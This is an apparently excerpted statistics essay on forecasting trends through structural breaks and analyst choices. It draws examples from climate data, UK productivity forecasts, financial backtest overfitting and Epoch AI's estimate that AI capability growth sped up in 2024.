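A break can be a jump in the level of a series, after which it grows at the old rate, or a bend, after which it grows at a new rate. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year, so that its base-2 logarithm rose from 1 in year 1 to 5 in year 5. If in year 6 it is only half what the old trend implies, perhaps because a factory burned down, and it then doubles every year again, its logarithms for years 6 to 10 are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If growth instead slows to half a doubling a year after year 5, they are 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5. The table shows the errors of three forecasting rules in doublings, with positive numbers for forecasts that were too high. The last two rules forecast one year ahead and are updated each year.

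| Break | Forecasting rule | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Extend the old line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump | Latest value plus old growth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump | Latest value plus latest growth | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bend | Extend the old line | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Bend | Latest value plus old growth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
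| Bend | Latest value plus latest growth | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The jump produces the larger error in year 6, but after it the old line is never wrong by more than a factor of 2. After the bend, the error keeps growing and reaches a factor of 5.7 by year 10. Restarting the line from the latest value immediately removes the error caused by the jump, but leaves a steady error after the bend. Copying the latest growth rate works well after the bend, but it overreacts to a jump, and in a noisy series it would treat every fluctuation as a new trend.

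The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry blame most serious forecast failures on shifts in level, by which they mean a shift in the average of whatever is being forecast. (For someone forecasting yearly growth, a bend in the series is a jump in average growth, so it counts.) To see why averages matter so much, suppose growth is 1 doubling a year on average and depends on some influence $z$, such as the price of chips:

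$$\text{growth} = 1 + 0.5\,(z - \bar z).$$

Let $z$ alternate between 1 above its average $\bar z$ and 1 below, so the forecasts alternate between 1.5 and 0.5. If $z$ stops mattering, growth is 1 every year, and the errors alternate between +0.5 and −0.5 and cancel out. If average growth drops to 0.5 instead, every forecast is 0.5 too high until someone changes the equation. A forecaster who ignored $z$ would be less precise but still right on average as long as the averages didn't change, so a crude curve can forecast acceptably for decades. Even a correct equation can fail as soon as an average changes.

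Standard equations fitted to British output growth from 1958 to 2007 missed badly in the 2008 recession because they kept pulling the forecast back towards the old average. Adding the latest error to each new forecast would have avoided the run of one-sided errors but made the forecasts noisier. Similar equations predicted unemployment well through the same recession. Output fell by 6 per cent, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 per cent, whereas a 2 per cent fall in output in the early 1990s had taken it from 7 to 10. Big cuts in interest rates had probably offset the effect of the fall in output on unemployment. Barbara Rossi (2022) makes the general point in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that a break in a forecasting equation's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change.

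### Why people notice breaks late

A bend starts small, and in its first year it is hard to tell from ordinary noise. How long it takes to stand out is a matter of calculation. Suppose the analyst knows the old line exactly, the slope changes by $\delta$ doublings a year, each data point has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $k$ points arrive each year. After $T$ years the standard error of the estimated change is about

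$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{3}{k\,T^3}}.$$

The evidence grows with the cube of time, so it builds up faster the longer we wait. Collecting more data each year helps much less, since eight times as many points a year only halve the wait.

In practice the old line is uncertain as well. The next table assumes seven yearly points before the break, a slope of 1 and noise of 0.5 doublings, close to the figures for the invented series in the first section. It shows how many years of data after the break a standard test, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, needs to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The last column assumes that the analyst must search for the date of the break. Testing more dates raises the risk of a false alarm, so the estimated change has to be about three standard errors from zero instead of two.

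| Change in slope | Date of break known | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles, from 1 to 2 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Halves, from 1 to 0.5 | 5 years | 8 years |

If a trend doubles every year, a doubling of its growth rate is detectable sooner than a halving, because the first changes the slope by one doubling a year and the second by only half a doubling. Eight years after growth halves, the old trend line is 4 doublings too high, a factor of 16. An analyst who waits for statistical proof of the slowdown may therefore be wrong by an order of magnitude before getting it.

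These figures also assume that the noise in one year is independent of the noise in the next. In climate data and many other series, the noise is correlated from year to year. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, showed that the years of data needed to detect a trend grow with both the size of the noise and this correlation. The dispute over global warming shows how long detection can take. In the early 2000s many people thought that warming had paused, but the slowdown was never statistically significant. Later the dispute was over whether warming had sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records up to 2023 and detected no change of slope after the 1970s. In one record, the most likely date for a change was 2012, with warming of 0.019°C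 a year before it and 0.029°C after. That is a rise of 53 per cent, but the slope would have had to more than double to be significant after eleven years. When they deliberately ignored the correlation between years, the method produced several false breaks.

Foster and Rahmstorf then still found no significant change in the raw data, even with 2024 included. But after they subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from each year's temperature, all five of their records showed a bend in 2013 or 2014, at over 99 per cent confidence. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, called the methods generally sound. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, urged caution in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. If the bend is real, scientists took about twelve years to find it, even in closely watched data.

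Institutions can be slow to give up a broken trend for other reasons. British productivity growth fell sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, but the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's official forecaster, kept expecting it to recover. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*, the OBR made its largest single cut to the forecast in November 2017, nine years after the crisis. It cut the forecast again in November 2025, to 0.7 per cent growth in 2026, as Moore reported in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. Even then, it expected growth to rise to 1 per cent by 2030. This reluctance is understandable, since a forecaster who dropped the old trend after every bad year would often have been wrong too.

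### How much old data to keep

Someone who knows that a break has happened still has to decide which data to fit. Data from before the break pull the estimate towards the old growth rate, which is bias. Throwing them away leaves few points, so the estimate depends heavily on noise, which is variance. If growth shifts by $\delta$ and the analyst averages $n_1$ old years with $n_2$ new ones, the mean squared error of the estimated growth rate is

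$$\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{s^2}{n_1+n_2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of yearly growth around its average, independent from year to year. With $s = 0.75$, about the spread in the invented series, the typical errors (the square roots of this expression) in doublings a year are as follows.

| Shift in growth | New years | Keep no old years | Keep 3 | Keep 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
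| 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

After a small break in a trend, keeping some data from before the break improves forecasts, even though that data is out of date. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proved more generally, in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, that the best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when few new observations exist, and when the series became noisier at the break.

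Using this result requires knowing when the break happened and how big it was, and estimates of both tend to be poor. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, when a large break came at observation 75 of 100, the standard method placed it at 62 on average. For small breaks, the best practical approach was often to average the forecasts from windows of many different lengths without dating the break. For large breaks, it was usually better to estimate the date first. No method was best in every case, so an analyst who reports a forecast from one window is making an assumption about breaks, even if they don't state it. Fitting the whole history assumes that no break was large enough to matter.

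### A test for breakdown

*Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005) tests for breakdowns in the forecasts themselves. Each forecast has a "surprise loss", which is the loss on the new observation (for example, the squared error) minus the average loss on the data used for fitting. The test averages the surprise losses and divides by a standard error. If the result is too far above zero, the forecasts have broken down, meaning that they are significantly worse than the fit suggested they would be.

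In the invented series, the line fitted to years 1–5 missed those years by 0.2 doublings four times and by 0.8 once, an average squared error of 0.16. It missed years 6 and 7 by 0.2 and 0.8, so the surprise losses are 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12 and 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48, which average 0.18. The average squared error in the held-out years was about twice that in the fitted years. This proves little, because the test relies on large samples both before and after the cutoff. Least squares also makes the squared errors in the fitted years as small as possible, so new errors are usually larger even when nothing has changed. Giacomini and Rossi offer a correction for the second problem.

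Their test checks only whether a forecasting rule has become worse than it used to be, so a rule that was always poor can pass, and one that has merely become noisier can fail although the trend is intact. When they applied the test to Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation, they found evidence of a breakdown and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set policy. Lucas had warned about this kind of failure. They also propose predicting the next breakdown by relating past surprise losses to economic conditions, which is more ambitious and requires a history with several breakdowns.

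### Is "the regime changed" just an excuse?

When a trend fails, its defender can always say that the trend was sound and the regime changed. Straight lines with enough breaks can fit any series, so no data could refute this defence. I think this objection is right about most claims of a break made after the fact, but such a claim is testable if it predicts something beyond the failure it was invented to explain.

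A break is supposed to last, so anyone claiming one has to propose a new trend line that beats the old one on later data. The supposed pause in global warming failed this test when the temperature kept climbing. Foster and Rahmstorf's bend toward faster warming can be tested soon, because if the new rate holds, the long-run trend will cross 1.5°C of warming before 2030 in all five temperature records. They also fitted a smooth curve in which warming speeds up gradually. Both fits reject steady warming, but they disagree about the current rate, which is 0.34–0.42°C a decade for the bend and 0.25–0.29°C for the curve, so rejecting the old line doesn't settle which new one is right.

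The cause of a break should also leave evidence outside the series. If a compute trend slowed because budgets ran out, company accounts should show flat spending, and AI developers with money to spare should still be on the old trend. If aerosols explain faster warming, independent measurements should show a decline in aerosols that began early enough. A defender who can't name any such evidence hasn't explained the error. The bend must also improve the fit by more than its penalty. Under the Akaike criterion from the previous section, that penalty is two points, one for the bend's date and one for the new slope, and it should be higher when the analyst was free to search for the date.

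A forecast that missed because the trend broke was still wrong, even when the evidence for the break is strong. The break shows that Hypothesis B was true, and anyone who relied on the extrapolation was as badly off as if the curve had been wrong from the start. Forecasters who attribute their misses to breaks should also expect more breaks. If breaks spoiled two of a forecaster's last eight forecasts, Laplace's rule gives a 30 per cent chance that a break will spoil the next one, and the published range should be wide enough to allow for that.

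## How do an analyst's choices help a trend pass?

Under Hypothesis C, there was no real trend and the curve passed its test by luck. The earlier Bayesian calculation made C very unlikely after a pass because a worthless curve had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, but that assumes the analyst tried one curve. If the analyst tries ten unrelated worthless curves, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. A reader who sees only the curve that passed should then give C a probability of about 22 per cent instead of 5, even if a real trend would be certain to pass.

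### One series, six results

Someone who fits a trend to AI progress chooses a metric (such as training compute, the price of computing or a benchmark score), a scale, which data points to include, a family of curves, an error measure and a rival forecast to beat. Most of these choices have several defensible options. With three metrics, two scales, three rules for including data points, three families of curves, two error measures and two rival forecasts, an analyst could run what a reader would think of as one test in 216 ways, and in more by varying the cutoff and start date.

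The invented series from the first section (1, 2, 8, 8, 16, 32, 128) shows how much an analyst's choices can matter. The straight line fitted to years 1–5 and the rule that repeats the latest year's growth both missed years 6 and 7 by an average of half a doubling, so they tied. The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

| What the analyst changes | Average error of curve | Average error of rival | Outcome |
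|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Squares the misses before averaging | 0.34 | 0.50 | Curve wins |
| Scores in original units | 29.6 | 32 | Curve wins |
| Fits only the years that set a new record | 0.49 | 1.25 | Curve wins |
| Uses "no change" as the rival | 0.50 | 2.00 | Curve wins |
| Fits a parabola instead of a line | 1.80 | 0.50 | Curve loses |

The record-only rule drops year 4 because it only equalled year 3. The latest growth rate is then one doubling in two years, and the rival that repeats this rate predicts badly. The parabola curves downwards and predicts that growth stops after year 6. Each row of the table would look reasonable if published alone, and four of the six would let the analyst report that the curve beat its rival.

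### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists call this kind of latitude "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the defensible choices an analyst can make that alter the result. The term comes from *False-Positive Psychology* by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), who showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly raises the rate of false positives, or findings of effects that don't exist. According to The NESS (2012), a sceptics' website, they demonstrated this by choosing an impossible hypothesis, that a treatment could make people younger and not just feel younger, and producing evidence for it.

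The arithmetic is simple if the tries are independent. An analyst who tests 14 worthless fits, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, has a chance of

$$1 - 0.95^{14} = 0.51$$

of getting at least one pass. Variations on a single fit are usually related, so 14 of them give a lower chance than this, but still more than 5 per cent.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that multiple comparisons can be a problem even for researchers who perform a single analysis in good faith, if the details of that analysis depend on the data. Suppose an analyst notices that one AI model lies far below the compute trend, finds that its developer counted operations in an unusual way, and leaves it out. The reason is sound, and the analyst has fitted only one line. But if that model had been on the line, the analyst would probably never have checked how its developer counted, so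 models that lie on the line because of a miscount stay in the data.

The American Statistical Association warned that readers can't draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman (2016) replied that readers would also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different. If somebody fitted a trend after seeing all the data, there is usually no way to find this out.

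A holdout doesn't help if the analyst uses it to choose a curve. Suppose the first curve misses the held-out years, 6 and 7, so the analyst tries two more and keeps the one that predicts those years best. The held-out years have then helped determine the curve, just as the fitted years did. Picking the best of 32 candidates by their holdout scores is like fitting five yes-or-no settings to the held-out data, since five such settings have 32 combinations.

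Hoeffding's inequality, which justified the holdout in the first section, covers one rule fixed in advance. If an analyst scores $k$ rules on the same cases, the limit on the chance that at least one score is badly off becomes $k$ times as large. With 1,000 held-out cases, the chance that a score is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.35 per cent for one rule. For 14 rules the limit is 19 per cent, and for 75 it exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

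### The best of many worthless strategies

Finance has the best evidence on how much all this matters, because investors have backtested trading strategies for decades and new market data keep arriving to check them against. They usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk. If $\mu$ is the strategy's average return above that of a safe asset such as a government note, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those excess returns, and there are $q$ returns a year, then

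$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

A fund that beats government notes by 8 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

How good will the best backtest look if a researcher tries $N$ strategies and none of them is any good? Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked this out. They start with the noise in a single estimate. If returns are independent draws from a bell curve, the Sharpe ratio estimated from $y$ years of data is approximately normal, with the true ratio as its average and a variance of

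$$\frac{1 + SR^2/2q}{y}.$$

A worthless strategy has a true ratio of 0, so the variance of its estimated ratio is $1/y$. With one year of data, the estimate is a draw from the standard normal distribution, so about one worthless strategy in six will show a ratio above 1.

The researcher keeps the largest of $N$ such draws. For large $N$, its expected value is approximately

$$E_N \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N e}\right],$$

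where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is a mathematical constant, $e \approx 2.718$, and $Z^{-1}[p]$ is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability $p$. For ten strategies, the two values of $Z^{-1}$ are 1.28 and 1.79, so $E_{10} \approx 0.423 \times 1.28 + 0.577 \times 1.79 \approx 1.57$. Ten useless ideas and a year of data are enough to produce a backtest that many investors would find attractive.

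More data reduces the noise. With $y$ years of data, the expected best ratio is $E_N/\sqrt{y}$, so keeping it at or below 1 requires a backtest of at least $E_N^2$ years.

| Strategies tried | Best ratio expected, 1 year of data | Best ratio expected, 5 years | Years needed to keep it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 128 | 2.62 | 1.17 | 6.8 |
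| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

Bailey and colleagues' best-known rule follows from this. They say a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent strategies, and that anyone who tries more is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. That is too strong, because the best of 45 strategies has a ratio of 1 on average and reaches 1 only about 44 per cent of the time. They also point out that staying under the limit doesn't make a backtest safe.

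The required backtest length grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from 45 strategies to 1,000 only doubles it. So even a rough count, such as whether the researcher tried three strategies or three hundred, would greatly help a reader who wants to discount a backtest. But published backtests almost never give any count.

The paper also demonstrates the effect on a random walk of 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, in which no trading rule has a real advantage. It searches 8,800 rules of the form "buy (or sell) on a certain day of the month, hold for so many days, and get out if the loss reaches a certain size". The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1 per cent probability that its true ratio was below zero. For 8,800 independent rules, the formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9.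 The actual ratio was lower, matching the prediction for about 100 independent rules, because many of the 8,800 hold nearly the same positions on nearly the same days.

In another simulation, random walks chosen for having the best Sharpe ratio in the first half of the data had ratios centred on 1.7 in that half and on zero in the second. The result is worse if the series tends to return to a long-run level. The strategy that did best in the first half has then climbed furthest above that level and has furthest to fall, so choosing the best backtest leads to losses on average.

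### Correcting for the number of trials

An analyst who knows how many trials took place can raise the pass mark to account for them. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) does this by extending the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which estimates the probability that a strategy's true ratio exceeds some benchmark. That probability depends on the distribution of returns as well as the estimated ratio. In an example from Lopez de Prado (2017), two funds both have an estimated ratio of 1.59, but the probability that the true ratio is above zero is 98.2 per cent for the fund whose returns follow a bell curve and 91.3 per cent for the other.

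The deflated Sharpe ratio replaces the benchmark of zero with the ratio expected of the best of $N$ worthless strategies. According to CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, the calculation accounts for the length of the record, any departure from a bell curve, the number of independent trials and how widely the trials' ratios varied. Suppose a strategy has a ratio of 1.5 over five years of monthly returns that follow a bell curve, and the ratios of all the trials varied about as much as they would by luck alone. If the researcher tried only this strategy, the probability that its true ratio is above the benchmark is 99.9 per cent. If it was the best of 45, the benchmark rises to 1.0 and the probability falls to 86 per cent. If it was the best of 1,000, the figures are 1.46 and 54 per cent.

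*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method that needs a full record of every strategy tried, but no formula for the noise. The analyst cuts the history into blocks, 16 by default in fynance's *pbo*, a software function that implements the method. The analyst then picks the best strategy on half of the blocks, tests it on the other half, and repeats this for all 12,870 ways of dividing 16 blocks into two sets of eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which the strategy that won on one half ranks below the median on the other. If no strategy has merit, the winner's rank on the other half is random and the share is around a half. A share near zero means that winners usually rank above the median on the other half too, though they may only be the best of a poor set.

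Both corrections address Hypothesis C but not Hypothesis B. The second even tests strategies on blocks that come before the data used to choose them, which assumes that the order of events doesn't matter.

### What happened to the published patterns

If unreported trials fully explained the patterns that finance researchers publish, those patterns should vanish as soon as the original study's data end. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 company characteristics, such as size or recent stock returns, that peer-reviewed papers had found to predict which stocks would do better than others. For most characteristics, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold the fifth with the lowest. They then compared the portfolios' returns across three periods: the years in the original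 study (27 on average), the gap between the end of its data and its publication (nearly five years), and the time since publication (13 years on average).

The design can separate luck from competition because they would weaken a pattern at different times. A lucky pattern disappears when the original data end, whether or not anyone has read about it. If the pattern is real and comes from mispriced stocks, traders can remove it by buying the underpriced ones and selling the overpriced ones, but most will start only after they have read the paper. The average portfolio earned 0.582 per cent a month during the original study period. The predictions below are changes from that return, in percentage points a month.

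| Explanation | Change before publication | Change after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pure luck | −0.582 | −0.582 |
| Real, and traders remove all of it | 0 | −0.582 |
| Real, and nobody reacts | 0 | 0 |
| What McLean and Pontiff found | −0.150 | −0.337 |

Returns from the patterns were 26 per cent lower once the original data ended, and 58 per cent lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 per cent as an upper bound on the effect of overfitting and similar statistical biases, because some traders probably saw drafts of the papers and acted on them before publication. The remaining 32 points are therefore a lower bound on the effect of publication. They could reject both the hypothesis that the patterns disappeared entirely and the hypothesis that publication changed nothing.

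Other findings support the trader explanation. After publication, trading volume in the affected stocks rose, and so did bets against the stocks that the pattern marked as overpriced. Returns held up better where trading was riskier and more expensive. McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell most for the predictors that had looked strongest in the original studies. Traders may have been most eager to exploit those predictors, but luck could also explain the drop, because the strongest results in a batch tend to be the ones that chance helped most.

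The 26 per cent decline is surprisingly small given the simulations with random walks. Published patterns in stock returns seem to have been mostly real, perhaps because researchers usually had decades of data and some reason to expect the pattern. More of the total decline came from traders reacting to publication, which is the kind of break Lucas warned about. A holdout test on the years before publication would have revealed the smaller decline and missed the larger one. The comparison with AI isn't exact, since traders profit by eliminating a pattern, while publicity about growth in training compute may attract money that prolongs the growth.

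Attempts to predict the equity premium, the return on the stock market as a whole above that of a safe asset, have gone much worse. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal and Welch, 2008) tested variables that economists had recommended for this, such as dividend yields and interest rates. The variables typically predicted well within the data used to fit them, but none would have helped an investor who forecast each period from earlier data only. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) used data to the end of 2021 to retest the 17 variables from the 2008 study, along with 29 that later papers had proposed. More than a third of the 29 were no longer statistically significant, even when the test included the years of data in which they were first found. Half of the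 rest predicted poorly out of sample, which left fewer than ten.

The two lines of research differ in how much independent evidence they have. Each month gives thousands of individual stock returns to compare, but only one return for the whole market. A trend in AI progress is closer to the whole-market case.

### Is a backtest safer than fitting all the data?

Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue against trusting only out-of-sample evidence. They were responding to economists who had often found that a variable predicted well over the full sample but poorly in a backtest, and concluded that the full-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian reply that backtests offer no more protection from a hidden search than full-sample tests do, because a researcher who has finished a backtest knows how the curve did and can try another before publishing.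 The same problem arises if many researchers each test one variable and journals publish the successes.

If the analyst corrects for the search, full-sample tests and backtests both give false alarms at the intended rate, and the better test is the one more likely to detect a real relationship. In their calculations that was usually the full-sample test, because a backtest leaves some data out of the fit. In the invented series, fitting five years instead of seven makes the estimated slope about 1.7 times less precise. A poor backtest result may therefore mean only that the test was weak, which could also explain the disappointing results for the equity premium.

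Inoue and Kilian also cite a result by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken that gives forecasters a reason to prefer backtests. If a relationship held for part of the sample and then stopped, a full-sample test will tend to detect it, while a backtest may miss it. Inoue and Kilian count this in favor of the full-sample test because they want to know whether the relationship ever existed. A forecaster wants to know whether it still holds, and for that purpose a test should fail after a break.

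Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, makes a related complaint about a test he invented with Roberto Mariano. They designed it to compare forecasts, but researchers mostly use it on backtests to decide which of several equations is right. Diebold argues that full-sample methods, such as the Akaike criterion, are simpler and more convincing for that purpose.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, defend backtests against part of this criticism. Overfitted curves usually do badly on new data, so an analyst has to try many more useless curves to find one that beats a simple benchmark out of sample than to find one that beats it in sample. In their simulation with 50 observations, a single useless curve with four predictors had a 5 per cent chance of beating the benchmark by a set margin in sample. An analyst had to search through 4,845 such curves to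 have the same chance of finding one that did so out of sample. They still call backtests "no panacea" and recommend reporting both kinds of result, since a curve that predicts well out of sample but fits poorly in sample has probably been lucky.

A holdout guards against overly complex models, so it does little when the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With AI trends, the analyst's freedom is mostly in choosing what to plot and which points to include, and a holdout doesn't penalize those choices.

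### A few short series and no count of the trials

Finance's corrections are hard to apply to AI. In their paper on the probability of overfitting, Bailey and colleagues cite a recommendation against holdout tests on fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. An AI trend has only a few dozen points, so cutting it into 16 blocks would leave two or three in each. No one has kept a record of the metrics and curves that people tried and dropped. Nor can anyone collect 97 independent AI trends and measure their average performance after publication, because the main series share the same chips, companies and investors.

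AI trends have a large advantage over market patterns because their growth is strong. Markets are so noisy that real and lucky patterns look alike. In the invented series, if the noise is half a doubling and independent from year to year, the slope over seven years is more than ten standard errors from zero. The best of 1,000 worthless fits would average about three standard errors from zero. Choosing the right chart is therefore not a plausible explanation for an exponential rise in training compute.

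The finer claims, such as that growth has sped up in the past two years or that an S-curve fits better than a straight line, are much less secure. They often have no more support than the best of 45 worthless fits, which averages 2.24 standard errors. They also matter most for a forecast several years ahead. An analyst can test them by running all the defensible versions of the analysis and publishing the spread of results, as the table of six versions does on a small scale. If most of the 216 possible versions show the bend, it doesn't depend on which version the analyst chose. The 216 versions overlap heavily and might amount to ten independent trials. In that case, a worthless claim would have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one test at the 5 per cent level, so a cautious reader would ask for a result at the 0.5 per cent level instead.

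The cleanest remedy is to give analysts no second try. David Leinweber and a co-author once presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the following six months of data. This was a real-time forecast, so they could not adjust the strategy once the data arrived. Bailey and colleagues cite this as a rare good example.

A reader also has to know how many people made forecasts. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud in which a manager emails a prediction for next month's stock market to a long list of people, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the manager drops those who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. If the list starts with 102,400 people, 100 of them will have received ten correct forecasts in a row after ten months. Honest forecasts of AI progress can produce the same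 result. If 100 people publish different curves and two years later everyone quotes the one that came closest, its record is the best of 100 attempts, even though its author made only one.

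## What goes wrong when the cutoff is chosen afterwards?

Someone who fits a trend may choose the start date of the series, the cutoff, and the date of a supposed break. If they choose these dates after seeing the data, moving any one of them can turn a failed test into a passed one. Readers who would question an unusual metric often accept without comment that a series starts in 2019 or that a test begins in 2024, because a date looks like a fact about the data rather than the analyst's choice.

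### One series and three dates

A new invented series has the values 1, 2, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 32, 256 and 256 over ten years. The base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 8 and 8. An analyst fits a line to the logarithms for years 1–6 and tests it on years 7–10. The line passes if its average miss is below 0.6 doublings, a factor of about 1.5. It rises by 0.77 doublings a year and is fairly close in years 7 and 8, but far too low in years 9 and 10.

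| What the analyst moves | Years fitted | Years scored | Average miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–6 | 7–10 | 0.96 | Fail |
| Start date, to year 3 | 3–6 | 7–10 | 0.50 | Pass |
| Cutoff, to the end of year 9 | 1–9 | 10 | 0.28 | Pass |
| Break date, to the end of year 8 | 1–6 | 7–8 | 0.39 | Pass |

An analyst could reasonably defend each change by arguing that the first two years covered a few small projects, that the latest data give the best fit, or that the leap in year 9 began a new regime that the old line shouldn't be expected to predict. A reader shown only one of the last three rows couldn't tell that the analyst had changed anything.

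The cutoff could fall at the end of any year from 3 to 9. Only the last of these seven cutoffs passes, and it leaves a single year to score.

### Searching for a good split

*Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) reports that standard tests of forecast accuracy produce far too many false positives when the researcher chooses the cutoff afterwards. False positives are most likely when the evaluation period is short, and a long evaluation period makes a test most likely to detect a real advantage.

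Suppose a curve is no better than its rival, the yearly differences between their errors are independent noise, and the series is long. At a cutoff fixed in advance, a 5 per cent test will wrongly declare the curve better one time in twenty. If the analyst can choose any cutoff that leaves between a tenth and nine tenths of the data for scoring, and reports the best result, the chance rises to about one in four. This chance depends on the ratio between the longest and shortest scoring periods allowed. Shortening the period from 20 per cent of the data to 10 adds as many chances of a lucky win as shortening it from 80 per cent to 40, so spurious wins are concentrated in short scoring periods.

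Hansen and Timmermann's correction takes the smallest p-value over all the splits and compares it with a stricter threshold that allows for the search. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, deal with the related choice of how many observations to use in each fit. They run the test for a wide range of window sizes and compare the largest or the average result with thresholds designed for that procedure. They also warn that a researcher who tries only one window may pick a bad one and miss a forecasting rule that works.

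Both corrections rely on large-sample theory, and ten yearly values are too few for it to hold. The practical alternative is to report the results for all seven cutoffs.

### How a break test works

The oldest standard method for testing a break date, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, applies when the analyst chooses the date before looking at the data.

1. Fit one curve to the whole series and add up the squared misses. Call the total $S_0$.
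2. Fit again, letting the parameter in question take one value before the date and another after it. Call the new total $S_1$. It can't be larger than $S_0$, because the second fit has more freedom.
3. Compare the improvement with the noise that remains. For one extra parameter, $n$ observations and $k$ parameters in the second fit,

$$F = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_1/(n-k)}.$$

If nothing changed, $F$ is usually around 1. In a long series it exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so a larger value counts as evidence of a break.

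The analyst of the invented series claimed that growth had changed after year 8. Yearly growth, in doublings, was 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 3 and 0. Fitting a single average of 0.89 gives $S_0 = 6.89$. Fitting separate averages, 0.71 for the first seven figures and 1.5 for the last two, gives $S_1 = 5.93$. Then $F = 0.96/(5.93/7) = 1.1$, which is far below 3.84 and even further below the threshold of 5.6 that applies with so few observations. One large leap followed by a flat year is weak evidence of a new growth rate, however much it affected the forecast.

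Analysts usually have no date in mind beforehand. They look at the chart, see a bend and test for a break there, which amounts to searching every date by eye. Richard Quandt proposed searching explicitly, by computing the statistic at each possible date and taking the largest. This requires a higher threshold than 3.84, and Donald Andrews calculated the correct thresholds in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). For one parameter, with the search confined to the middle 70 per cent of the sample, the 5 per cent threshold is about 8.7. An analyst who searches those dates but still uses 3.84 will find a statistically significant break in about 42 per cent of long series that have none.

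Andrews's thresholds are valid only for a series whose behaviour is stable apart from the possible break, which excludes series with a trend or with noise that accumulates from year to year. Vogelsang (1997) produced separate tables for breaks in a trend, with higher thresholds when the noise accumulates.

### When did AI progress speed up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the best score to date, using models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 candidate dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The fitted line rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a speed-up that Epoch rounds to 90 per cent. Epoch also found a 40 per cent speed-up, in October 2024, in the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit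 that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50 per cent probability.

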